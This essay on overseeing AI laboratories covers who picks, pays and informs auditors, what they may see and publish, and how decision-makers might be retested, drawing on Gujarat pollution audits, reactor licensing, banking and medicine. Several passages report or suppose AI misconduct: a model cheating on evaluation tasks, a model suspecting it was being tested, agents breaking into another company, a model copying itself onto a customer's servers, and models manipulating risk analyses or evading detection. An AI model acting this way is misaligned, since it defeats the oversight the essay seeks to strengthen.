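3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

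The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

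The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement was not simply a result of the experiment attracting more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell by less, and that drop could have been chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the strongest reason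 to cut pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the average effect, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

The four changes were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They argue that the changes support each other. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor subject to backchecks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants hired their own auditors.

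Two conditions in Gujarat made honest auditing more useful than it might be at an AI laboratory. First, the auditors measured something with a legal limit, and a second team could measure it again. Second, the regulator acted on what it knew. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that submitted audits, so owners had good reason to care what an honest auditor would write.

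### Selecting and paying AI auditors

On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations it had chosen to work with its internal models and systems. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit outside auditors with access similar to an employee's. The four are METR, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and two research laboratories, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi, a critic of the terms, considers them credible partners.

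Two of them have had or will have another role at the company. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test methods for preventing models from scheming. That experience makes it better at the job, but it may also have to judge work it helped to shape. The conflict is greater for Goodfire, which will help to debug models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. This work is valuable but closer to consulting than to auditing. A laboratory that wants both should hire different organisations for each.

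Who pays the auditor also matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. METR has avoided this problem by declining payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. But it still needs a company's cooperation to do its work. An AI auditor that takes no fee therefore still has a reason to avoid offending the company, which may deny it access next time.

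A fund like Gujarat's would therefore need to come with guaranteed access. Developers could pay a levy into it, and an outside body could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified organisations. A developer could object to an auditor with a specific conflict of interest, but could not choose the replacement. A second auditor would then repeat a random fifth of the tests.

One objection is that very few organisations could do this work. Brundage and colleagues want to increase the number quickly through an accreditation programme, with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees accountants in the United States. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the work well but whose employers would gain from more demand for audits. Even with only four candidates, assigning auditors by lot would stop a company from rewarding the most lenient one.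 It would also make it harder to match each auditor's skills to the job, so each speciality might need a separate draw.

Existing and proposed rules don't go nearly this far:

- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that hired a lenient auditor would not break the law. OpenAI describes its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord.
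- **The EU Code of Practice.** Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assurance about their risk management, with results going to the board or a similar body. The company can decide whether to use employees or outsiders.
- **California's AB 1405.** The bill's 2025 text would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 before carrying out audits required by statute. It would also have let people report misconduct by auditors.
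- **California's SB 813.** As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries.

The approach in SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek certification. However, if they could choose among several certifiers, the most lenient would attract the most customers. This is how the old system in Gujarat went wrong, even though its auditors were certified. Enrolment helps exclude unqualified auditors, but it doesn't change who hires them.

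### What the auditors may see

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the finished model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. It could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if METR counted cheating as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. It relied partly on scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

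METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour and reported it. But it warned that future models might behave better only because they had learned to avoid detection. It said an ordinary test before release could not rule this out, and that auditors would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

An earlier evaluation by Apollo shows how much an auditor's findings can depend on access to a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not hiding its abilities, and an auditor who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt this. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected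 a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible to readers. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for all advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Stating an audit's level would help prevent the common public misunderstanding that outsiders who "audited" a model could see everything.

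OpenAI's November agreements appear to fall between the first two levels. They give auditors material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models, source code and training data. But each auditor has a narrow task, and OpenAI controls much of what they can access. The following details come from ITPro, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine's criticism may be biased.

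| Auditor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
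| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which nobody has defined |

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that outside auditors need to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also objects that none of the auditors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which will probably deter anyone worried about retaliation.

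OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of audit and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Auditors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. The company has a security problem, because anyone who can see a model's weights or training methods might leak or steal them. But reading sensitive material and taking it away are different risks. Gomez and colleagues discuss tiers of access, time limits and "clean rooms" (secure environments for examining sensitive material). These methods can prevent copying without limiting what auditors may ask.

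The auditor should also choose the sample. If the company lists all employees who worked on a training run and the auditor picks ten at random, the company cannot steer the auditor towards the most loyal ones. The company could reasonably withhold some records, as long as the auditor can publish how many and why.

### Who may publish

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the test. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions and that the two sides informally understood OpenAI would check only for confidential material. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Few auditors are this frank about their limits, and a reader of another report under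 the same terms could not tell whether the company had used its veto.

Apollo negotiated better terms, which thezvi quotes. It will publish two reports and include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can conclude.

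The rule on conversations is weaker. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but perhaps not what it was. This is still a considerable improvement on METR's terms in June, because OpenAI can no longer secretly block a finding.

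A company and its auditor will sometimes disagree in good faith about what is confidential. OpenAI's announcement includes a protocol for resolving disputes. The most convincing arbiter would be someone from outside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the board, executives and in some cases regulators. The auditor should send the full version directly to the board so that executives cannot soften it first.

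### The employees who talk to auditors

Auditors depend on employees who will explain things to them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how they can lose such contacts. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July.

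Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang thought the dismissals would teach others to keep quiet.

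OpenAI denies this. It says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) quotes a spokesperson telling the Wall Street Journal that an internal investigation had confirmed the breaches. The company added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The researchers published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside experts and to protect open discussion. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

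An outsider can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company must be able to punish real breaches of confidentiality, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut its ties with METR, but six weeks later OpenAI named METR as one of its four auditors. Still, even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its remaining staff now have reason to wonder what they can safely tell an auditor.

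Clear rules made in advance would reduce this problem. A laboratory could write down what its contact person may share, log what they do share, and ask someone outside the company to review any dismissal of a contact within a year of the audit. The log would protect an honest employee from dismissal on a pretext and the company from a false accusation of retaliation.

### How long an auditor should stay

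The usual remedy for auditors who become too friendly with a company is to replace them regularly. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The rule had little effect on honesty, because every auditor who left one plant needed another plant to hire it. Rotation works better when the company does not choose the successor. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for the auditors of public companies, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

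Auditors can also leave too soon. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's four months will allow a much closer look, but its team may still be learning how the company works near the end of that period.

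The best compromise is probably a single term of two or three years, long enough for an auditor to see several generations of models, with no renewal to hope for. Terms should overlap so that a new auditor can learn from the previous one. Brundage and colleagues also call for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit firms. Without them, an auditor could write a mild report in the hope of a job at the company, or a former employee could audit decisions made by recent colleagues.

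Auditors who work inside a company for that long may start to see its risks as its staff do, which is what Vaughan found among those who oversaw the O-rings. The auditors should therefore remain part of an outside organisation, where colleagues who have never worked at the company read their drafts critically.

### When a second auditor makes things worse

Different auditors often miss the same defects, as repeated reviews do, which limits the benefit of hiring several. If each of two auditors misses 30% of defects and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But suppose that 20 out of 100 defects appear only in records that neither auditor may see, and that each auditor independently misses 10 of the other 80. Each still misses 30%, but together they miss about 21%. Adding a third auditor under the same restrictions would hardly help, but giving the auditors access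 to those records would.

Political scientist Scott Sagan explains how additional checkers can reduce safety in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which considers whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. Each extra guard is another person who might help a thief. Guards may become less careful because they expect their colleagues to notice anything they miss. Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

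Adding auditors at an AI laboratory could create new risks. Every auditor with access to the model weights adds some risk of theft. An auditor may also look less carefully at a problem that another auditor seems to be covering, and even a moderate drop in care can cancel the benefit of having a second auditor. If two auditors each miss 55% of defects instead of 30% because they rely on each other, together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, which is no better than one careful auditor. Executives may also approve a doubtful release because they expect the auditors to object if it is dangerous.

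OpenAI's four auditors have mostly separate tasks, which limits this kind of reliance but also means that most hazards get no more than one outside check, although the announcement of four auditors may suggest more. A laboratory that wants a second check should ask two auditors to examine the same hazard with different methods and to submit their findings before seeing each other's. To keep its executives from relying on the auditors, the laboratory can require the executives to record their own decision on a release, with reasons, before they read either report.

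## Re-examining the people who decide

Asking executives to record their own decision on a release is useful only if they can judge the evidence. Many professions test this ability once, on entry, and then trust experience. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors' work. In 32 of them, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome. Doctors may also not notice their own decline. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment* (Davis and colleagues, 2006) found little or no relationship, or an inverse one, in 13 of 20 comparisons between doctors' ratings of themselves and outside assessments.

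Requalification replaces this trust with a repeated test.

### Reactor operators

Anyone who works the controls of an American power reactor needs a personal licence from the NRC, and so do the senior operators who direct them. The rules are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* reproduces. Each licence covers one plant and ends if the holder leaves the company that runs it. To keep it, an operator has to meet several requirements:

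| Requirement | Interval |
|---|---|
| Work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Every quarter |
| Pass an operating test | Every year |
| Pass a comprehensive written examination | Every two years |
| Have a medical examination | Every two years |
| Complete a training programme, with the next one following promptly | At most 24 months |
| Renew the licence | Every six years |

In the operating test, operators must show they can carry out a broad sample of their duties, usually on a simulator of their own control room. The standard training programme includes 27 exercises. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15, including stuck control rods, every two years. A plant can use a different programme if it bases the training on a systematic analysis of the job and the NRC approves it.

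If operators fail a test, the NRC can require them to complete more training, and prove that they have, before they return to licensed duties. They must pass to renew their licence. First-time applicants must wait two months after a first failure and six months after a second before reapplying, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 55.35*.

The shift requirement instead addresses experts who have moved to desk jobs. An operator who works too few shifts in a quarter can return to the controls only after 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had no such rule for the technical experts who oversaw its contractors.

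The weakness of this arrangement is that the company running the plant normally writes and marks the requalification tests, and it will be short of staff if its operators fail. The NRC can set the examination itself instead. Companies must also keep the papers, with the operators' answers, until the licence comes up for renewal, so an inspector can check the marking years later. According to the NRC's *Oversight Program*, inspectors generally examine each plant's programme every other year. They also aim to watch some requalification training every quarter, although the NRC lets them postpone this.

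Paperwork under Part 55 takes an estimated 171,299 hours a year for 94 respondents, or about 1,820 hours each (Federal Register, 2025). That is roughly one full-time employee per respondent. The figure excludes training but also includes first-time licensing.

The rules may soon loosen. In September 2026 the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor regulations that would, among many other changes, add flexibility in licensing control-room staff (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. The NRC has already finished separate rules for new kinds of reactor, and the text in eCFR still limits the training cycle to 24 months.

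It is hard to measure how much requalification improves safety at these plants, because every operator has to do it and there is no comparison group. The requirement also covers only people who work in the control room, so the chief executive of a power company can decide how much to spend on maintenance and training without ever taking a test on reactors.

### Submarine crews

People who each pass an individual test can still fail as a group, so the US Navy examines the whole crew that runs a ship's reactor about once a year, in the Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination. A board of officers who have run naval reactors comes aboard for a few days at sea. They review the ship's records, question sailors, give written exams and order drills for events such as a sudden reactor shutdown or a steam leak. The board reports to the fleet commander, so the captain has no authority over the people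 who grade the ship. A crew that fails must retrain and be examined again before resuming normal operation, and the captain or the chief engineer may lose their job.

An AI laboratory could copy this quite closely. An outside team would arrive and announce, for example, that a model appears to have copied itself to a customer's servers and that the head of security is on a flight. The team would watch the chief executive, the safety officer and the chair of the board decide what to do. The exercise would show much better than a written test whether they know who has the authority to shut the model down, and whether they ask for the right evidence first.

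Even these programmes have had serious failures. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from its nuclear programme for cheating on an examination at a training site in South Carolina. That year the US Air Force also discovered that dozens of nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency test or had known about the cheating. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide on promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. A laboratory can reduce the temptation to cheat by writing new questions each time and reporting only whether someone passed.

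### Bankers

In November 2013 a committee of the British parliament asked Paul Flowers, who had chaired the Co-operative Bank until that June, how large the bank's assets were. He said £3 billion, but the correct figure was £47 billion. The regulator had interviewed and approved him in 2010, and the bank had since discovered a £1.5 billion shortfall in its capital.

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 and later extended it to most financial firms. Regulators approve the most senior managers before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. At least once a year, the firm must consider whether there are grounds for withdrawing approval. The firm itself must also certify a larger group of less senior staff, whose work could significantly harm the firm or its customers. Every year it checks each person's honesty,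 competence and financial soundness to certify that they are fit and proper. A certificate lasts at most 12 months and the person may not do the job without one, so it works like the expiry clauses that safety frameworks lack.

The regime has no standard examination, and the employer decides what counts as competence. The evidence that it works is mostly opinion. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, so the figure probably overstates the improvement.

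Its effect on accountability is easier to document. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for days or weeks. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure a supplier was ready. The written responsibilities showed who should have checked. But his approval and the yearly reviews had not prevented the failure, and the fine came five years later.

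Firms complain that the yearly certification has become an expensive formality. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of the statute so that regulators could replace them with something lighter, and set a goal of halving the burden of the whole regime. The firms may well be right. If a firm renews nearly every certificate from a form, the yearly check costs a lot and finds little. Testing fewer people more rigorously would probably be a better response than giving everyone a lighter form.

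### Doctors

British doctors have had to revalidate every five years since December 2012, which for most does not involve an examination. They have an appraisal each year, for which they collect evidence of training, complaints, and feedback from patients and colleagues. A senior doctor, usually the medical director where they work, then recommends that the General Medical Council renew their licence, asks for more time, or reports that they are not taking part.

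In 2004, the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, criticised an earlier version of this plan. The inquiry's chair, Dame Janet Smith, argued that a system built on appraisals would not really evaluate whether a doctor was fit to practise. Sir Keith Pearson reviewed the working system in *Taking Revalidation Forward* (2017) and found that it had made appraisal more regular and strengthened oversight. He also heard many complaints about the time doctors spent gathering documents.

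The United States relies more on examinations, and researchers there have measured some of their effects. Specialists in internal medicine who first certified in 1990 or later have certificates that expire, while those who certified earlier have theirs for life. In *JAMA* in 2014, Gray and colleagues compared doctors who had certified in 1991, and had to recertify, with doctors who had certified in 1989 and did not have to. The requirement made no measurable difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, but the cost of care grew by about $167 less per patient a year, or 2.5%, with the requirement. In the same issue, Hayes and colleagues compared 105 doctors at four hospitals for military veterans on ten measures of care and found no significant difference between those with time-limited certificates and those with lifetime ones.

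These results suggest that making people recertify has little effect by itself, but what the examination measures does seem to matter. In a 2021 study in *BMJ Open*, another team led by Gray examined elderly patients' visits to doctors for new problems that are easy to misdiagnose. The patient died within 90 days after about 7 in 1,000 of these visits. Doctors in the top third for diagnostic questions on the recertification examination had 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 visits than those in the bottom third. The study was observational, so higher-scoring doctors may also have had healthier patients or better hospitals. Several of the researchers worked for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the examination and charges for it.

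In 2014 the board added frequent new requirements, including projects in which doctors assessed their own practice. Doctors quickly lost patience with the paperwork. More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the requirements, and in February 2015 the board apologised and suspended the most unpopular parts. Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi estimated that year that the programme would cost $5.7 billion over ten years, about 90% of it in doctors' time. The board now lets doctors answer a few questions every quarter instead of sitting one long examination every ten years.

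The contrast between the two American findings by Gray's teams is the part of this record most useful to a laboratory. Testing people's judgement on realistic cases can separate stronger decision-makers from weaker ones, but requiring them to collect certificates probably cannot.

### Who decides at AI laboratories

AI companies have no equivalent of any of these systems. Their published documents identify the people and committees that judge severe risks, but contain very little about what those people need to know.

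At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The policy details the officer's duties, which include interpreting the policy and making sure that safety work has enough resources. But it describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and sets no qualifications, term or removal rule for the post, though it does set qualifications for outside reviewers. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder, who took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan is well able to follow the science, but the founders' stakes in the company are worth billions, and the policy would allow a less qualified successor.

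The lack of a rule on removing the officer also matters, because the officer presumably answers to the chief executive, who must agree to the same reports and could have reason to want a more accommodating colleague. Banks in the European Union cannot remove their head of risk without the board's prior approval. Anthropic's staff can report the officer to a member of the board if they suspect a breach of the policy, but the company has no safeguard against an honest officer who is out of date.

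The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal rules. When Anthropic described it in 2023, it had five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Their backgrounds included AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve for one year and elect their successors, and Anthropic must brief them regularly on training, tests and safeguards. Nobody checks what they have understood, and trustees who depend on the company's briefings may find it hard to spot what is missing.

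OpenAI's main safety body is the Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. After the company reorganised in October 2025, the committee became part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board, which gives him some distance from commercial decisions. Below the committee, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, required the group's members to have enough expertise to analyse risk reports and said that membership should rotate every year, although OpenAI's leaders could reappoint people. The expertise requirement is the closest any of the three companies has come to publishing a qualification for its decision-makers, but the framework did not say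 who would check the expertise or how.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers decisions to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council for trust and compliance. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, and senior executives chair the Responsibility and Safety Council.

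| Who decides | Qualifications | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | None in the policy | None in the policy | None in the policy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2023 description) | No financial interest; backgrounds described in general terms | One year | Sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent |
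| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (2023 version) | Enough expertise to analyse risk reports | One year, renewable | None in the framework |
| Google DeepMind's councils (2025 version) | None in the framework | None in the framework | None in the framework |

The boards have ordinary company rules on electing and removing directors, but the safety frameworks do not require directors to know anything about AI. One defense of this arrangement is that some of the people concerned are leading researchers, though their expertise would also make a test of their knowledge easier for them to pass. Directors recruited for their experience in finance or government are much less likely to have that expertise, and even a leading researcher may have stopped reading raw test results years ago.

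### A test with planted flaws

The example that follows is an illustration, and no laboratory is known to use such a test. Once a year, each decision-maker receives a risk report of realistic length about an imaginary model. The examiners have planted ten flaws in it. The reader has a day, works alone, and has to find at least eight. The flaws might include these:

- The summary states that no attack succeeded, but an appendix lists two that did.
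- The testers examined an earlier version of the model than the one the company plans to release.
- The testers gave up after an hour, although the attackers described in the report would have weeks.
- A chart counts one successful attack five times, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

If a reader notices each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of finding exactly eight, nine and ten:

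45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰.

For *p* = 0.9 this is 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349, or about 93%. The last column of the table shows how often someone would fail two such tests in a row, with a new report each time.

| Chance of noticing each flaw | Chance of passing | Chance of failing twice in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 53% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 0.5% |

A single test separates strong readers from weak ones quite well, but removing someone after one failure would be too harsh. A reader with *p* = 0.9 who takes the test every year for four years has about a 25% chance of failing at least once. If readers lose the position only after failing twice in a row, with training in between, only about one strong reader in 200 would lose it by bad luck. Most weak readers would lose it unless the training improved them, which would be the better result. The company should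 not offer unlimited resits, because a weak reader has a 42% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

A laboratory needs to try out the pass mark before anyone's job depends on it. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors to a medical journal's reviewers. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. At that rate of detection, fewer than one reader in 200 would find eight of the ten. The reviewers were volunteers with other work to do, and some of the errors may have been subtle, but a laboratory that set the mark at eight without a trial might still fail everyone it tested and then quietly drop the test. It could first try the report on a dozen people whose judgement it trusts and adjust the difficulty until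 most of them pass.

The scoring also has to discourage people from objecting to everything, because a reader who calls every paragraph doubtful will catch all ten flaws. The examiners could ask for a reason with each objection and allow no more than, say, five mistaken ones.

Boards decide together, so they should also take a version of the test as a group, as submarine crews do. If three directors each have an independent 60% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The group would then pass the test about 98% of the time, provided that each director speaks up and the others listen. A board that does much worse either shares blind spots or has a chair who talks over people.

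Some of the planted flaws should concern evidence that a model could have falsified. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and also be capable of manipulating it. Decision-makers will then need to ask which results a person has checked independently. They should also take at least part of the test without AI, because an executive who can find flaws only with a model's help is relying on the kind of system the report is about.

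### Setting the test for a chief executive

A chief executive's subordinates cannot set this test, because they depend on the person they might have to fail. The full board is not much better if the chief executive sits on it and helped choose the other members. A committee of directors with no financial interest could commission the test, and an outside organisation could write and mark it. At Anthropic, the trust could commission it instead. The examiners need recent experience with advanced models, just as the Navy's examiners have run reactors, but the obvious candidates work for competitors or for the few organisations that already audit the company. Retired researchers from several laboratories, each serving for a few years, might be the best choice.

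The penalty also has to be one that a board would impose. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days, while most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. After that, few boards will remove a popular chief executive over a test. They could more easily suspend the chief executive's right to approve risk decisions, as a power plant takes an operator off shift. The chief executive would still run the company, but a deputy who had passed the test would sign the safety decisions until the chief executive's next attempt. The company could publish how many of its decision-makers took the test and how many passed, without giving scores.

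The most serious objection is that such a test may select people who agree with the examiner. Experts on AI risk disagree about basic questions, such as how much weight to give a model's stated reasoning or how likely a model is to hide its abilities. If an examiner counts trusting the model's reasoning as a flaw in a report, a director who has good grounds for trusting it will lose a point. After a few years, everyone who decides would share the examiner's opinions, and the laboratory would have lost the disagreement it most needs when a premise fails. The same could happen in the other direction if the company picked examiners who think most risks are exaggerated.

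A laboratory can limit this by planting only flaws that have a definite answer, like the four above. Before the test, two experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is should independently confirm that every flaw is real. Half the flaws should make the model look safer than it is, and half should make it look more dangerous, so that neither general suspicion nor general optimism helps. Readers should be able to appeal against the marking and should earn credit for any real mistake the examiners did not plant.

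These precautions make the test fairer but also narrower, because examiners cannot score the hardest decisions at a laboratory, which involve evidence that competent people read differently. The examiners could add one unscored case of this kind and ask each decision-maker to write down what evidence would change their mind. If that evidence later arrived, the board could compare each person's answer with what they did.

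## Giving findings the power to stop work

Even when executives are competent and auditors are honest, an accurate finding can change nothing because work continues before anyone acts on it. During the American submarine Thresher's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand sea pressure. They found 14% below standard, which suggested that more than 400 joints could be defective. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the yard tested only as many joints as it could without delaying the ship. Thresher left for sea trials with most of them untested.

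On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed, and that spray had shorted electrical equipment and caused the reactor to shut down. The crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

### A certificate that the Navy can refuse

Less than two months later the Navy founded SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme. SUBSAFE covers only whether the hull and pipes will keep the sea out, and whether the crew can get back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with reactors, weapons and workplace accidents. This narrow scope makes strict enforcement practical. If a programme could hold a ship in port over any defect, commanders would soon demand exceptions, but few people will argue for diving in a ship that might leak.

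Within that scope, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Neither a welder's long experience nor an estimate that a failure is improbable counts as evidence. If the record for a part is missing, the Navy cannot certify the work, however good it is.

SUBSAFE uses two kinds of audit. A certification audit examines one submarine after construction or major maintenance, by sampling the records and the installed equipment. The Navy has to resolve any deficiencies it finds before it approves sea trials and unrestricted operation. A functional audit examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's own headquarters. It checks whether the organisation's procedures can still produce work fit to certify, so it can catch decay before it affects a ship.

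Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who has studied the programme, emphasises how it divides authority. The programme manager is responsible for the ship, its cost and its schedule. A separate technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to accept departures from them, so the manager can choose only among options it has approved. A safety and quality office checks that the evidence exists. Each can withhold agreement to certification, and a manager who is running late cannot overrule the other two.

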